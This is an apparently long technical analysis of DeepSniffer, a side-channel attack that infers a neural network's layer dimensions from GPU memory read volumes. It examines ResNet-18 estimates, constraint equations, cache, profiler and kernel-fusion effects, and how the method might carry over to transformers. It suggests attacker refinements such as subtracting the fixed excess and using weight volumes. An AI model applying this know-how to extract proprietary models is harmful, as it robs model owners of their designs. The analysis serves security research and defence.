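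Add layers can also serve as a starting point. They miss the cache about as often as ReLUs do, and in the preprint, Hu and colleagues suggest using them in much the same way where branches split or meet. The attacker would first have to halve the read volume of an add layer with two inputs.

A concatenate layer's output size is the sum of its branches' output sizes. If one branch delivers 14 × 14 × 256 = 50,176 numbers and another delivers 14 × 14 × 128 = 25,088, the output has 75,264. Summing is safer than using the layer's own read volume, because the caches can supply up to about half of its input.

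Mislabelling a layer can also make the size estimates for its neighbours wrong. The extra ReLU that DeepSniffer inserted in the last block of ResNet-18 does not affect the shapes, but it could have distorted a volume. If the attacker mistakes a batch normalisation for a ReLU there, the estimate is 8% too high, because batch normalisation also reads four constants for each of the 512 channels. The sizes published for that block show no such error.

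### The input and output of the whole network

The first convolution has no ReLU before it, and the last layer of a classifier usually has none after it. In the preprint, Hu and colleagues instead get the first convolution's input size and the last layer's output size from the PCIe link. The CPU copies the images to the GPU before the network runs and copies the scores back afterwards, and an attacker on the link can see the size of each copy. For ResNet-18 with one image at 32 bits per number, the input copy would be 602,112 bytes and the output copy, which holds 1,000 scores, would be 4,000 bytes.

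A copy size can be ambiguous on its own. A copy of 150,528 bytes could be a 112 × 112 colour image at four bytes per number, or a 224 × 224 image at one byte per number that the GPU converts later.

An attacker who knows the image resolution can also calculate N × b from the size of the copy. Dividing 602,112 bytes by the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 × 3 image gives 4, which could mean one image at four bytes per number or two images at two bytes. Either way, dividing a ReLU's read volume by 4 gives the feature map size for a single image, if the images arrive in the same number format that the network uses internally. Hu and colleagues do not describe this calculation.

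The 2020 paper leaves out the copy sizes. It takes the number of input channels to be three, since it deals with computer vision.

### Fully connected layers

Hu and colleagues define the accuracy of a size estimate as 1 minus its deviation from the true size. They report accuracies of up to 98% for convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, add and concatenate layers, but the text gives no average. The sizes of the other four layer types come largely from the ReLUs, so the five results are not independent.

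The estimates were worse for fully connected layers. Hu and colleagues explain that these layers usually come at the end of a network, where layers pass on fewer numbers. The caches can then hold much of a ReLU's input, so its miss rate drops and its read volume no longer reflects the size of the feature map. ResNet-18 is also harder to estimate because average pooling between its last ReLU and its fully connected layer reduces 25,088 numbers to 512, which makes the ReLU's output 49 times as large as the fully connected layer's input.

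As a substitute, the team uses the read volume of the fully connected layer itself. They give no formula, but the structure of the layer suggests one. For a single image, a layer from I numbers to O numbers reads I × O weights and I inputs. Leaving aside its biases (one constant per output), the read volume is

R_fc ≈ b × I × (O + 1)

If the attacker knows from the copy size that O is 1,000, a volume of 2,050,048 bytes at four bytes per number gives I = 512, which is correct for ResNet-18. Without O, the attacker learns little more than the product of I and O. A layer with 256 inputs and 2,000 outputs, for example, would read only 0.05% less. In a network with several fully connected layers, the attacker could start from the last one and work backwards, since each layer's input is the output of the one before.

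The substitute should work best for single images, because the GPU then uses each weight only once, so a cache saves little. NVIDIA calculates that a fully connected layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about one operation per byte for a single input, compared with 315 for a batch of 512. In a large batch, the GPU applies the same weights to many inputs, and the inputs and outputs make up a larger share of the traffic.

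### The ResNet-18 estimates against the true sizes

Hu and colleagues print their estimates for all 17 ReLUs in ResNet-18, but not the true sizes. Those follow from the dimensions that He and colleagues list for the network. Setting the two side by side, which neither version of the DeepSniffer paper does, gives this comparison:

| Feature map | True size | Estimated size | Excess | Relative error |
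|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 | 803,008 | 192 | 0.02% |
| 56 × 56 × 64 | 200,704 | 200,968 (4 ReLUs) | 264 | 0.13% |
| 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 | 100,544 (2 ReLUs) | 192 | 0.19% |
| 28 × 28 × 128 | 100,352 | 100,616 (2 ReLUs) | 264 | 0.26% |
| 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 | 50,368 (3 ReLUs) | 192 | 0.38% |
| 14 × 14 × 256 | 50,176 | 50,440 (1 ReLU) | 264 | 0.53% |
| 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 25,280 (3 ReLUs) | 192 | 0.77% |
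| 7 × 7 × 512 | 25,088 | 25,352 (1 ReLU) | 264 | 1.05% |

Every estimate is too high by exactly 192 or 264 numbers. The excess does not grow with the feature map, so the relative error rises from 0.02% to about 1% as the layers shrink. For this network, the estimates are more accurate than the reported figure of up to 98%.

Cache hits cannot explain the excess, because they lower the read volume. A miss rate of 98% would have made the first estimate about 16,000 numbers too low. All 17 estimates were slightly high, which suggests that practically every read reached the counter, even for the last feature maps. This is surprising, because those maps take up only about 100 kB and a cache could easily hold them. It also means that the caches did not cause the trouble described for fully connected layers in any of these ReLUs. If they caused it elsewhere, it was probably with smaller inputs, such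 as the short lists of numbers passed between fully connected layers.

Hu and colleagues do not comment on the excess, which is 768 or 1,056 bytes at four bytes per number. On the newer Pascal cards that Lym and colleagues modelled, the smallest memory transaction is 32 bytes, so the excess would be exactly 24 or 33 transactions. A fixed number of extra reads per GPU kernel would fit the pattern, perhaps to fetch the kernel's own instructions and settings, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

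A fixed excess causes a larger percentage error for smaller feature maps. A 7 × 7 map with 32 channels holds 1,568 numbers, so reading 192 extra numbers would make the estimate 12% too high. For a list of 512 numbers, the error would be 38%. The ReLU method would therefore be unreliable for small layers even if the caches never held any of their input.

The attacker could probably remove most of this error. DeepSniffer already requires running thousands of known networks on similar hardware, and the attacker could measure the excess in those runs. Subtracting it would leave two possible sizes for each ReLU, 72 numbers apart, one of which would be exactly right. Hu and colleagues do not make this correction, and they regard the dimensions as the least important of the three things they recover. They also warn that the results of this step may depend on the platform.

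## From feature map size to height, channels and filter size

A feature map size is one number, and the attacker has to turn it into a height, a width and a channel count. The attacker also has to find each convolution's filter size, stride and padding, which a ReLU's read volume doesn't measure directly. Even an exact size therefore leaves a candidate set of all the dimensions consistent with what the attacker observed. Hu and colleagues shrink this set with equations and a few assumptions about how people design image classifiers, then choose from it at random.

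### The constraint equations

Let F be the estimated size of a layer's output for a single image. The equations connect F with the layer's input and output dimensions:

| Layer | Height | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1 | C_out = F / (H_out × W_out) |
| Pooling | H_out = ⌊(H_in + 2P − K) / S⌋ + 1 | C_out = C_in = F / (H_out × W_out) |
| Batch normalisation, ReLU | H_out = H_in | C_out = C_in |
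| Add | H_out = H_in for every branch | C_out = C_in for every branch |
| Concatenate | H_out = H_in for every branch | C_out = sum of C_in over the branches |
| Fully connected | none | C_out = F |

Width follows the same equations as height. Because the layers feed one another, a choice for one layer restricts the choices for the next.

Hu and colleagues also assume that the image has three channels, feature maps are square and the stride is 1, which they describe as common settings. The attacker then tries filter sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on, and solves for the remaining values.

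The first two assumptions determine the dimensions of the input image. If the attacker knows that the image holds 150,528 numbers, they can divide by 3, the number of channels, to get 50,176, which is 224², so the image is 224 × 224. The attacker doesn't know the channel count of any other feature map in advance.

For a convolution with a known input, there are only two equations for five unknowns: K, S, P, H_out and C_out. Fixing the filter size and stride still leaves three unknowns, but the requirement that all dimensions be whole numbers usually determines them. For example, suppose a 3 × 3 filter at stride 1 on a 56 × 56 input produces an output size of exactly 200,704. Without padding, the output height would be 54, but 200,704 is not divisible by 54². Padding of 1 gives a height of 56 and exactly 64 channels. Hu and colleagues write in their preprint that the padding and number of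 channels follow once the attacker has assumed a reasonable filter size and stride.

### Splitting a size into height and channels

That example took the input height as given. An attacker who doesn't know it has to find every way of writing 200,704 as H² × C. H² must divide 200,704, which is 2¹² × 7², so the height can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64, or seven times any of these. That gives 14 factorisations, including 56² × 64, which is correct for ResNet-18, and 28² × 256.

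OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, gives the general rule. Each prime in the factorisation contributes half its exponent, rounded down, plus 1, and multiplying these numbers gives the count. For 200,704, that is (6 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 14. Assuming that the height and width are equal therefore cuts the number of ways to split 200,704 into a height, a width and a channel count from 546 to 14. The assumption would fail for a network that processes wide camera frames.

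Many of the 14 would make no sense as layers of an image classifier, such as a single pixel with 200,704 channels, but at least two occur in practice. In the ResNet dimensions that He and colleagues list, ResNet-18 has feature maps of 56 × 56 × 64 and ResNet-50 has feature maps of 14 × 14 × 1,024, both of which hold exactly 200,704 numbers. A ReLU would read the same volume for either, so even a perfect measurement of that volume couldn't distinguish them.

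### Allowing for errors in the estimate

The estimate for this feature map was 200,968, only 0.13% too high. An attacker who treated the estimate as exact would find only two possible heights, 1 and 2, because 200,968 is 2³ × 25,121 and 25,121 has no square factor. The other estimates for ResNet-18 also rule out the true height, and none allows a height above 8.

Arbitrary whole numbers have few factorisations of this form, at most π²/6 (about 1.6) on average according to a bound in OEIS. Feature map sizes have far more because designers favour dimensions with many factors of two.

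A solver therefore also has to accept sizes near the estimate, which adds many candidates. Suppose the attacker considers only a height of 224 and its repeated halvings (112, 56, 28, 14 and 7). An exact size of 200,704 allows one channel count for each of these heights. Sizes within 1% of 200,968 allow 110 combinations of height and channel count. Most have small heights, where adding or removing a channel barely changes the total. A height of 56 still allows only 64 channels, but a height of 7 allows anything from 4,061 to 4,142. Hu and colleagues do not state what tolerance they used, although their published sizes require one.

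Subtracting the fixed excess of 192 or 264 numbers would avoid the problem. For 200,968, this gives either 200,776 or 200,704. The first again allows only heights of 1 and 2, so the second must be right. Few sizes are multiples of a large square, so an attacker can use this property to check the measurement. The same check can also weaken defences that falsify the volumes.

### A halved size and the stride-1 assumption

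ResNet-18's feature maps shrink from 200,704 numbers to 100,352 because the height and width halve while the number of channels doubles. He and colleagues adopted this as a design rule, and it halves the feature map size whatever the image size. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook, lists ResNet-18's feature maps for a smaller image as 24 × 24 × 64, 12 × 12 × 128, 6 × 6 × 256 and 3 × 3 × 512, each with half as many numbers as the one before.

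The attacker sees only that the feature map size has halved to 100,352. The true dimensions are 28 × 28 × 128, but 56 × 56 × 32 gives the same size, with the height unchanged and the number of channels halved.

Assuming a stride of 1 makes the attacker choose the wrong one. At stride 1, a convolution without padding reduces the height by K − 1, so going from 56 to 28 would take a 29 × 29 filter. Any filter of ordinary size leaves the height at or near 56, and of those heights, only 56 divides the size evenly. The solver must then attribute the whole reduction in size to the number of channels.

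In ResNet-18, the first convolution, the max pooling and the first convolution of each of the last three stages all have a stride of 2, as do the convolutions on the shortcuts beside them. The max pooling escapes the assumption, because pooling keeps the number of channels. Its output is a quarter the size of its input, so the height must have halved, and at stride 1 that would take a window more than half as wide as the feature map. For the convolutions, nothing in the sizes rules out a stride of 1. Applying the assumption to all of them, with exact sizes and filters no larger than 7 × 7, gives:

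| Size | True dimensions | Dimensions with stride-1 convolutions |
|---|---|---|
| 802,816 | 112 × 112 × 64 | 224 × 224 × 16 |
| 200,704 | 56 × 56 × 64 | 112 × 112 × 16 |
| 100,352 | 28 × 28 × 128 | 112 × 112 × 8 |
| 50,176 | 14 × 14 × 256 | 112 × 112 × 4 |
| 25,088 | 7 × 7 × 512 | 112 × 112 × 2 |

This network satisfies every equation, even though it loses channels with depth until only two are left, whereas the true network gains them. The add layers do not rule it out, because the convolution on each shortcut is wrong in the same way as the convolutions beside it, so the branches still match. The average pooling before the fully connected layer does not rule it out either, because a 7 × 7 window gives the required 49-fold reduction in both networks. It reduces 7 × 7 × 512 to 1 × 1 × 512 in the true network and 112 × 112 × 2 to 16 × 16 × 2 in the wrong one.

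An attacker who knows that many classifiers end with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to a single number, could correct the last row. The pooling layer's 512 outputs would then mean 512 channels, and the feature map before them would have to be 7 × 7. The attacker could work backwards from there. Hu and colleagues do not mention this step or say whether they kept the stride at 1 where the size fell. The preprint requires only a reasonable stride and shows one for each convolution in its examples, so they may have applied the assumption loosely.

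### Filters that leave the size unchanged

Even when the attacker has every height and channel count right, the filter sizes remain open. Dumoulin and Visin show that at stride 1, any filter with an odd K leaves the height unchanged if the padding is (K − 1) / 2:

H_out = H_in + (K − 1) − K + 1 = H_in

They call this half padding or same padding, and note that designers use it extensively. A 1 × 1 filter needs no padding, a 3 × 3 filter needs 1, a 5 × 5 filter needs 2 and a 7 × 7 filter needs 3, and all four then produce the same output size. This also holds at stride 2 when the input height is even, because each filter then exactly halves it.

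The weights, by contrast, take up very different amounts of memory. For two of ResNet-18's convolutions, at 4 bytes per number:

| Filter | Weights, 64 to 64 channels (bytes) | Weights, 512 to 512 channels (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
| 3 × 3 | 147,456 | 9,437,184 |
| 5 × 5 | 409,600 | 26,214,400 |
| 7 × 7 | 802,816 | 51,380,224 |

The convolution's own read volume could therefore help identify the filter size, though more easily in some layers than in others. With 64 channels, the input feature map takes up 802,816 bytes. If the GPU reads everything once, changing the filter from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 raises the total by only 16%, and a few repeated reads of the input could hide that increase. With 512 channels, the input is only 100,352 bytes, and the same change multiplies the total by more than eight, so even a very rough measurement should be enough to distinguish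 the two filter sizes.

The size of the weights would also reveal the stride-1 error. A 3 × 3 convolution with two input and two output channels has 144 bytes of weights, while the true layer has 9.4 MB. Running time is another check, because a convolution takes K² × C_in × F multiplications. For the same filter and output size, the true layer needs 256 times as many multiplications as the one with two input channels. Hu and colleagues recorded the read volume and running time of every GPU kernel but used neither in the equations for convolutions.

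Errors in the size estimates also make the filter harder to determine. The earlier example was a convolution at stride 1 on a 56 × 56 input, with filters of up to 7 × 7 and padding of at most (K − 1) / 2. If the output size is exactly 200,704, there are four solutions, one for each filter size. If the attacker accepts any output size within 1% of 200,968, there are 13. The additional solutions include a 3 × 3 filter without padding, whose output is 54 × 54 × 69, and a 7 × 7 filter without padding, whose output is 50 × 50 × 80.

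### How the choices multiply

Since a network has many layers, a few choices for each soon make an enormous candidate set. Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas (2018), in *Cache Telepathy*, express the total as

number of candidates = Σ (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_L)

where x_j is the number of possible dimension choices for layer j, L is the number of layers, and the sum runs over every possible way of connecting them. An attacker who has recovered the connections from memory addresses has only one term in the sum, but still has to multiply across all the layers.

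Yan and colleagues attacked networks running on CPUs and estimated how many architectures an attacker would face without a side channel. They allowed each convolution 32 output channel counts (the multiples of 64 up to 2,048) and 11 filter sizes, or 352 combinations, and each fully connected layer six sizes. VGG-16 has 13 convolutions and three fully connected layers. Even an attacker who knew the type and order of every layer would therefore face 352¹³ × 6³ candidates, or roughly 3 × 10³⁵ (the paper gives about 4 × 10³⁵), each of which takes hours to days to train.

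Knowing the feature map sizes helps a great deal, but the remaining options for each layer still multiply across the network. ResNet-18 has 20 convolutions, counting the three on shortcuts. If the attacker knows every size exactly, considers only the four filters in the table with their matching padding, and fixes all the strides at 1, there are 4²⁰ possible combinations of filters, about 1.1 trillion. If the attacker also allows a stride of 2 wherever a convolution changes the size, the height may either halve or stay the same in four places, which multiplies the total by 16, to nearly 18 trillion.

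The add layers prevent it from growing further. In a block with a plain shortcut, the output must have the same height as the input. The block has no layer that could restore a reduced height, so neither convolution can halve it.

Candidate sets can be smaller. *Revealing CNN Architectures via Side-Channel Analysis in Dataflow-based Inference Accelerators* (Weerasena and Mishra, 2023) reports that an earlier attack on specialised accelerator chips, which observed only transfers to and from main memory, left 24 possible structures for AlexNet.

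### Repeated blocks and customary channel counts

Designers rarely choose each layer's dimensions separately. VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers are grouped into five blocks, and the layers within each block are the same. An attacker who assumes this makes five choices instead of 13, which reduces the possibilities for the convolutions from 352¹³ to 352⁵, or about 5 trillion.

The effect is stronger in ResNet-18. An attacker can see that its blocks repeat the same sequence of layers. If all 16 convolutions on the main path of the blocks share one filter size, the three on the shortcuts share another, and the opening convolution has its own, there are only 4³ = 64 combinations of filter sizes. With the 16 possible sequences of heights, the total is 1,024.

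Restricting channel counts to customary values leaves only three of the 16 sequences. If every count must be a multiple of 64, as Yan and colleagues assume, the first convolution cannot produce 224 × 224 × 16, and the second stage cannot be 56 × 56 × 32. In two of the remaining sequences, the number of channels falls from one stage to the next, which seldom happens in classifiers of this kind. The third is ResNet-18's. Combined with the limit of 2,048 channels, the same rule reduces the 14 factorisations of 200,704 to three: 56² × 64, 28² × 256 and 14² × 1,024.

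Requiring the channel count to be a multiple of 64 also removes the extra solutions that a 1% tolerance allows for a single convolution. Of the 13 solutions, only the original four remain. Yan and colleagues use similar rules to turn imprecise measurements into exact dimensions, and reduce the candidate set for VGG-16 to 16.

These rules describe habits that designers can ignore. DenseNet, for example, adds 32 channels at a time, so a block that starts with 64 channels has 96 after its first layer. A solver that accepted only multiples of 64 would discard the right answer. The rules become less reliable as architectures become more unusual, and owners may be more eager to keep unusual architectures secret.

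### Four dimension sets chosen at random

Hu and colleagues drew four sets of dimensions at random from those that satisfied the equations for ResNet-18, and all four differed from the original. They needed four architectures because their adversarial attack crafts each misleading image against four substitute models at once. They write that they "neither assure nor aim to obtain" precise dimensions. In the preprint, they show two example solutions and acknowledge that the result is not unique, but point out that all the solutions belong to the same architecture family.

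The team describes the copies as "slightly different" from ResNet-18 but does not measure the difference. The equations do not guarantee a slight difference, since they also allow the network that ends with two channels. If the four filter sizes were equally likely in every layer, a random draw would get only five of the 20 filter sizes right on average. How close the copies came to the original therefore depends on how the team made the draw and which filters, strides and channel counts it considered reasonable, and it does not report either.

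ResNet-18 is a published architecture, so an attacker who recognised its sequence of layers could have looked up the dimensions. Hu and colleagues used four sets of dimensions that were all wrong, and so tested the case of a private network, where the attacker knows the layers and their order but cannot look up their sizes.

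## How caches, fused kernels and compression distort the volumes

Hu and colleagues overestimated ResNet-18's feature map sizes by at most about 1%, and a solver needs that kind of accuracy to narrow down heights and channel counts. Estimates would be less accurate for many other networks and GPUs, though an attacker could partly correct some of the errors. Caches and kernel fusion are more serious problems, because either can remove almost all of a ReLU's memory reads.

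### Causes that shrink or enlarge a volume

Cache hits always make the estimate too low. At a miss rate of 98%, the error is 2%. At 50%, a 56 × 56 × 64 feature map, which holds 200,704 numbers, appears to hold 100,352, the size of the feature maps one stage later in ResNet-18. Software can also deliberately increase cache hits. NVIDIA's *L2 Cache Control* describes a setting that makes a chosen range of memory more likely to stay in the L2 cache. A ReLU whose input lay in that range might read very little from memory.

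Caches also delay writes, so some of a layer's output may reach memory while a later GPU kernel is running. An observer would count those bytes towards the later kernel, making its write volume too high and the earlier kernel's too low.

According to NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide*, the GPU reads memory in sectors of 32 bytes. This can make a volume too high, because it includes whole sectors even when the threads need only part of each. When 32 threads read 32 neighbouring four-byte numbers, they need four sectors, or 128 bytes. If every number lies in a different sector, they need 32 sectors, or 1,024 bytes. A ReLU reads neighbouring numbers, so it reads almost no unneeded bytes.

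Address shuffling doesn't change the total number of bytes read. The GPU translates a program's address into a physical address and then into a location in the memory chips, and Hu and colleagues list this unknown mapping as one of the attacker's obstacles. Doubleword's *What happens when a GPU writes memory* describes a GPU that chooses one of 36 L2 cache slices by applying a function to the physical address. An attacker therefore can't measure a feature map's size by subtracting its first address from its last, but can still count the bytes. Shuffling matters more when a probe covers only one of, say, eight memory channels. If the GPU spreads the data evenly, multiplying the count by eight gives roughly the right total. Otherwise, the estimate can be too high or too low.

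Workspace traffic increases a convolution's volume, while a different convolution algorithm can increase or decrease it. Hu and colleagues observed that the implementation can change over time even for the same model, so two recordings of the same convolution may show different volumes. Neither workspace traffic nor the choice of convolution algorithm affects how many numbers a ReLU reads.

Unified memory can make read volumes lower than the amount of data a kernel uses. It gives the CPU and GPU a single address space, and the GPU fetches data from the CPU's memory only when a kernel needs them. In *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out that these data go straight into the GPU's cache, so reads from GPU memory no longer show how much the kernel used. This should affect convolutions more than ReLUs, because a convolution's weights start out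 in the CPU's memory, whereas the GPU has just produced the ReLU's input. The team instead used the size and delay of the transfers from the CPU's memory, and recovered layer sequences with 95% accuracy for almost all the networks they tested.

### Batch size, number format and compression

A wrong batch size or number format multiplies every estimate by the same factor. Mistaking a batch of eight images for one makes each feature map seem eight times too large, and mistaking 16-bit numbers for 32-bit ones makes it seem half its true size. With the height fixed at 56, an estimate of 64 channels would become 512 in the first case and 32 in the second. The ratios between layers stay correct, so the attacker can still see where the feature maps shrink.

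A network that mixes number formats doesn't preserve those ratios. Switching from 32 to 16 bits halves the bytes without changing any dimension, so it looks the same as halving the size of a layer's feature map. Mohammadi and colleagues list mixed precision among the sources of noise in side-channel recordings, along with variable input sizes and compiler optimisations. Hu and colleagues expect their attack to work on networks with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers if the framework schedules the layers in much the same way. Their argument applies to recognising the layers but doesn't solve the problem of estimating their sizes.

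Compression makes the measured volumes too low, possibly by an amount that depends on the input image. NVIDIA notes that the L2 cache includes compression hardware. Feature maps are easiest to compress after a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zeros. Suppose that half the numbers in a 56 × 56 × 64 feature map are zero, and that a simple format uses one bit per number to mark the zeros and stores each remaining number in its full four bytes. The feature map then takes 25,088 + 401,408 = 426,496 bytes, or 53% of its uncompressed size. DeepSniffer would avoid some of this error because it measures what a ReLU reads, and most of the zeros appear only in what the ReLU writes.

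Pruning removes weights or whole channels from a trained network. When it removes channels, the feature map really does get smaller, and the ReLU's read volume gives the correct new size. But a layer might go from 64 channels to 51, and a solver that accepts only multiples of 64 would then reject the right answer. Removing scattered weights leaves the feature maps at full size and affects only the convolution's own traffic. (Some attacks, covered in the next section, are designed for compressed networks.)

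### The 98% miss rate and the K40's cache

Most of ResNet-18's feature maps are smaller than the K40's 1.5 MB L2 cache, so a miss rate above 98% is surprising. The first ReLU's input takes up 3.2 MB, but the inputs of the other 16 ReLUs range from 100 kB to 803 kB.

The GPU also writes each of these inputs just before the ReLU reads it. For the last twelve ReLUs, everything the previous layer read and wrote would fit in the cache. For example, an add layer in the 28 × 28 stage reads two feature maps and writes a third, a total of 3 × 401,408 = 1,204,224 bytes. If the cache kept its contents from one GPU kernel to the next, these twelve ReLUs should have read very little from memory. But the published estimate for each one matches a full read plus 768 or 1,056 bytes.

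The L2 cache normally keeps its contents between kernel launches, and an answer in *Do GPU architectures have Persistent Last-Level Cache Across Kernel Launches?* states that NVIDIA GPUs do not clear it. The driver must clear the L1 caches between dependent kernels because separate L1 caches can hold different versions of the same data, according to a manual passage quoted in *Cache data invalidation between kernel calls*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. The processors share the L2 cache, so it doesn't have this problem.

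However, one user reported in the thread *L2 flush policy across kernels* that running the same small vector addition twice, with the profiler's cache clearing turned off, produced no L2 hits the second time. No one there explained why.

### The profiler as a possible cause

Hu and colleagues measured the volumes with nvprof, which may have caused the misses. A GPU can count only a few kinds of event at once. NVIDIA's *Profiler User's Guide* explains that when a user requests more, nvprof by default runs each kernel several times. It also runs the kernels one after another while it counts, so a network whose branches normally run at the same time would produce a more orderly trace than a probe would record.

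The documentation for nvprof's successor, Nsight Compute, shows how repeated runs can disturb the caches. Before the first run, the tool saves all the memory that the kernel can access, and before each later run it restores whatever the kernel changed. Three of ResNet-18's convolutions alone have 28 MB of weights, and copying that much through a 1.5 MB cache would push out any feature map. Nsight Compute also clears the caches before each kernel it measures, even if it runs the kernel only once, according to a reply in *Question about cache metrics*.

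If nvprof did something similar, the 98% miss rate mostly reflects the profiler rather than the network. An attacker with a real probe would then see much smaller volumes for the later ReLUs, and the size estimates would fail for most of ResNet-18.

A test on an older card gives some evidence against this. In *Understanding Caching/Flushing Behavior/Performance in computeprof for Kepler*, a user profiled two small kernels on a GTX 680, a card from the same Kepler generation as the K40. The first kernel had an L2 hit rate of 100%, although no earlier kernel had used its data. The user suspected that the profiler had run the kernel several times, so that the early runs loaded the data into the cache. Repetition would then cause hits, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. However, the test is unreliable, because the array held 65,536 four-byte numbers (256 KB), twice what the user believed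 the cache could hold, and the reported hits and misses did not add up to the number of requests.

The drop in accuracy at fully connected layers also suggests that nvprof didn't empty the cache before every kernel. If it had, a ReLU near those layers should have missed the cache as often as any other. But Hu and colleagues write in the preprint only that the caches "probably" filter the data, and in the 2020 paper that they "may". The fixed excess could also explain the drop, since it makes the estimates for short lists much too high. Cache hits would make them too low, so the direction of the error would help to tell the two causes apart, but the team doesn't discuss it.

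The concatenate layers are better evidence because their miss rates were measured. A concatenate layer mostly copies its inputs, reading each number once, so with an empty cache it should miss on nearly every read, as the add layers did. Its miss rate is reported only as "more than 50%". If many of its reads did hit the cache, some data from the preceding branches had probably survived there.

Alternatively, the counter may have recorded every read that reached the L2 cache, including those the cache could serve. The user with the GTX 680 notes that Kepler cards do not keep ordinary reads in L1. All of a ReLU's reads would therefore reach L2, and their total would match the size of its input whatever the cache held. This would also explain why all four ReLUs in the 56 × 56 stage gave exactly the same estimate. It would not explain the 98% miss rate, which Hu and colleagues report separately,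 and they do not name the counter in either of their papers. If this explanation is correct, a probe on the memory bus would not measure the published volumes.

Repeating the measurement on a newer card could easily give a misleading result. nvprof fully supports NVIDIA's GPUs only up to the Volta generation, so newer cards require Nsight Compute, which clears the caches by default. The measured ReLU miss rates would then be near 100% on almost any card, so a meaningful test would have to turn off cache clearing.

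Clearing the caches affects running time as well. *CUDA Performance Hot VS Cold Measurement* reports that one kernel took 0.0095 milliseconds with its data in the cache and 0.0141 without, 48% longer. DeepSniffer recognises layers partly by their running times, so an LSTM trained on profiler data might do worse on a device running normally. An attacker could avoid this by training on probe recordings instead.

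### Larger caches on current GPUs

The A100's L2 cache, as noted earlier, can hold even the largest feature map in ResNet-18. The H100's is larger still, at about 50 MB according to Modular's *gpu memory*. At four bytes per number, the caches can hold one feature map for roughly this many images at a time:

| Feature map | Bytes per image | K40 (1.5 MB) | A100 (40 MB) | H100 (50 MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
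| 112 × 112 × 64 | 3,211,264 | 0 | 13 | 16 |
| 56 × 56 × 64 | 802,816 | 1 | 52 | 65 |
| 28 × 28 × 128 | 401,408 | 3 | 104 | 130 |
| 14 × 14 × 256 | 200,704 | 7 | 208 | 261 |
| 7 × 7 × 512 | 100,352 | 15 | 417 | 522 |

With 16-bit numbers, twice as many images fit in the cache. These are upper limits, because the cache also has to hold other data, such as the ReLU's output. Still, a system that classifies one image at a time on an A100 could run every ReLU in ResNet-18 with hardly any reads from memory. The method would need large batches, with hundreds of images per batch for the last stage.

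DeepSniffer is aimed at edge devices, some of which may suit it better. Arm designs the GPUs in many phones. According to a reply in *cache data invalidation between kernel calls in opencl*, a thread on Arm's community forum, the drivers for two of its recent GPU generations, Bifrost and Valhall, always write out the L2 cache after running kernels and clear it before running more. If they do this around every kernel, a ReLU has to fetch its whole input from outside the GPU, however small the input is. The 98% assumption would then hold regardless of cache size. Hu and colleagues left mobile GPUs for future work.

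### Kernel fusion removes the ReLU's reads

A ReLU reads its input from memory only if it runs as a separate GPU kernel. Software can instead apply max(0, x) to each output of the convolution while it is still on the chip. Software can also fold batch normalisation into the convolution. In a trained network, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by one constant and adds another, so the software can multiply the convolution's weights by the first constant in advance and then add only one number per channel.

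The start of ResNet-18 shows how much traffic this saves. For one image at 32 bits per number, with each kernel reading its data once and no help from the caches, the volumes are:

| GPU kernel | Read volume (bytes) | Write volume (bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 639,744 | 3,211,264 |
| Batch normalisation | 3,212,288 | 3,211,264 |
| ReLU | 3,211,264 | 3,211,264 |
| Total for separate kernels | 7,063,296 | 9,633,792 |
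| One fused kernel | 640,000 | 3,211,264 |

Fusion cuts total traffic by 77% and eliminates the ReLU's read volume of 3,211,264 bytes, on which the size estimate depends. The remaining read volume is the convolution's, which combines the image and the weights.

The fused kernel's write volume still equals the size of the output feature map, so an attacker could try to use that instead. This would work for outputs too large for the cache. A smaller output might stay in the cache until after the kernel has finished, or never reach memory if the next layer uses it and the software then reuses the space. Hu and colleagues inferred write volumes from reads, which fusion would prevent.

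*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) shows this kind of fusion in TVM, a compiler for neural networks. By default, TVM merges as many simple operations as it can into the convolution before them. In one example, it combined part of a convolution with an addition and a ReLU, and running the three separately took significantly longer.

Hu and colleagues suggest TVM as a possible defence because its optimisations might make the kernels harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that TVM behaves too predictably to work as a defence. They let it search for the fastest version of a convolution with 200, 400 and 800 trials, and each search produced the same program, with very similar running times and memory reads. An attacker could therefore learn to recognise fused kernels by training on them, but would still need another way to estimate the layer sizes.

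Fusion is a standard feature of software for deploying networks, including TVM, PyTorch's optional compiler and NVIDIA's TensorRT, which merges convolutions with the ReLUs that follow them. PyTorch's default mode is convenient for research and produces the signal DeepSniffer relies on. It is unclear how many deployed networks still run in that mode, but car and camera manufacturers have good reason to compile their networks, since a faster network needs less hardware.

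### What carries over to transformers

Many transformers use GELU or SiLU in place of ReLU. This makes little difference to the read volume, because these functions also turn each input number into one output number and have no weights. Some transformers multiply the result by a second list of numbers, so a kernel that does both steps reads twice as much. As with ReLU, the estimate works only if the software runs the activation as a separate kernel and that kernel reads its data from memory.

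The dimensions would be easier to work out in a transformer than in an image classifier. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a fixed-length list of numbers. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and the activation receives 16,384 two-byte numbers for each. Its read volume is then 32,768,000 bytes. An attacker who knows the prompt's length and the number format can divide this volume by 2,000 to get 16,384, without having to guess a height or a filter size.

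Text generation is different because the model usually produces one token at a time. The same activation then reads only 32,768 bytes, which would fit in a cache. The layer before it might multiply a list of 4,096 numbers by a matrix of 4,096 × 16,384 weights. Those weights take up 134,217,728 bytes, about 4,000 times as much as the activation's input. Nearly all the memory traffic is weights, and even the H100's cache is too small to hold the matrix.

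This rules out the ReLU estimate but makes the weights easier to measure. As with fully connected layers, a matrix's read volume gives only the product of its input and output sizes. But a transformer often contains square matrices too. If one accounts for 33,554,432 bytes of reads at two bytes per weight, each side is √16,777,216 = 4,096 weights long. Dividing the larger matrix's 67,108,864 weights by 4,096 then gives its other dimension, 16,384.

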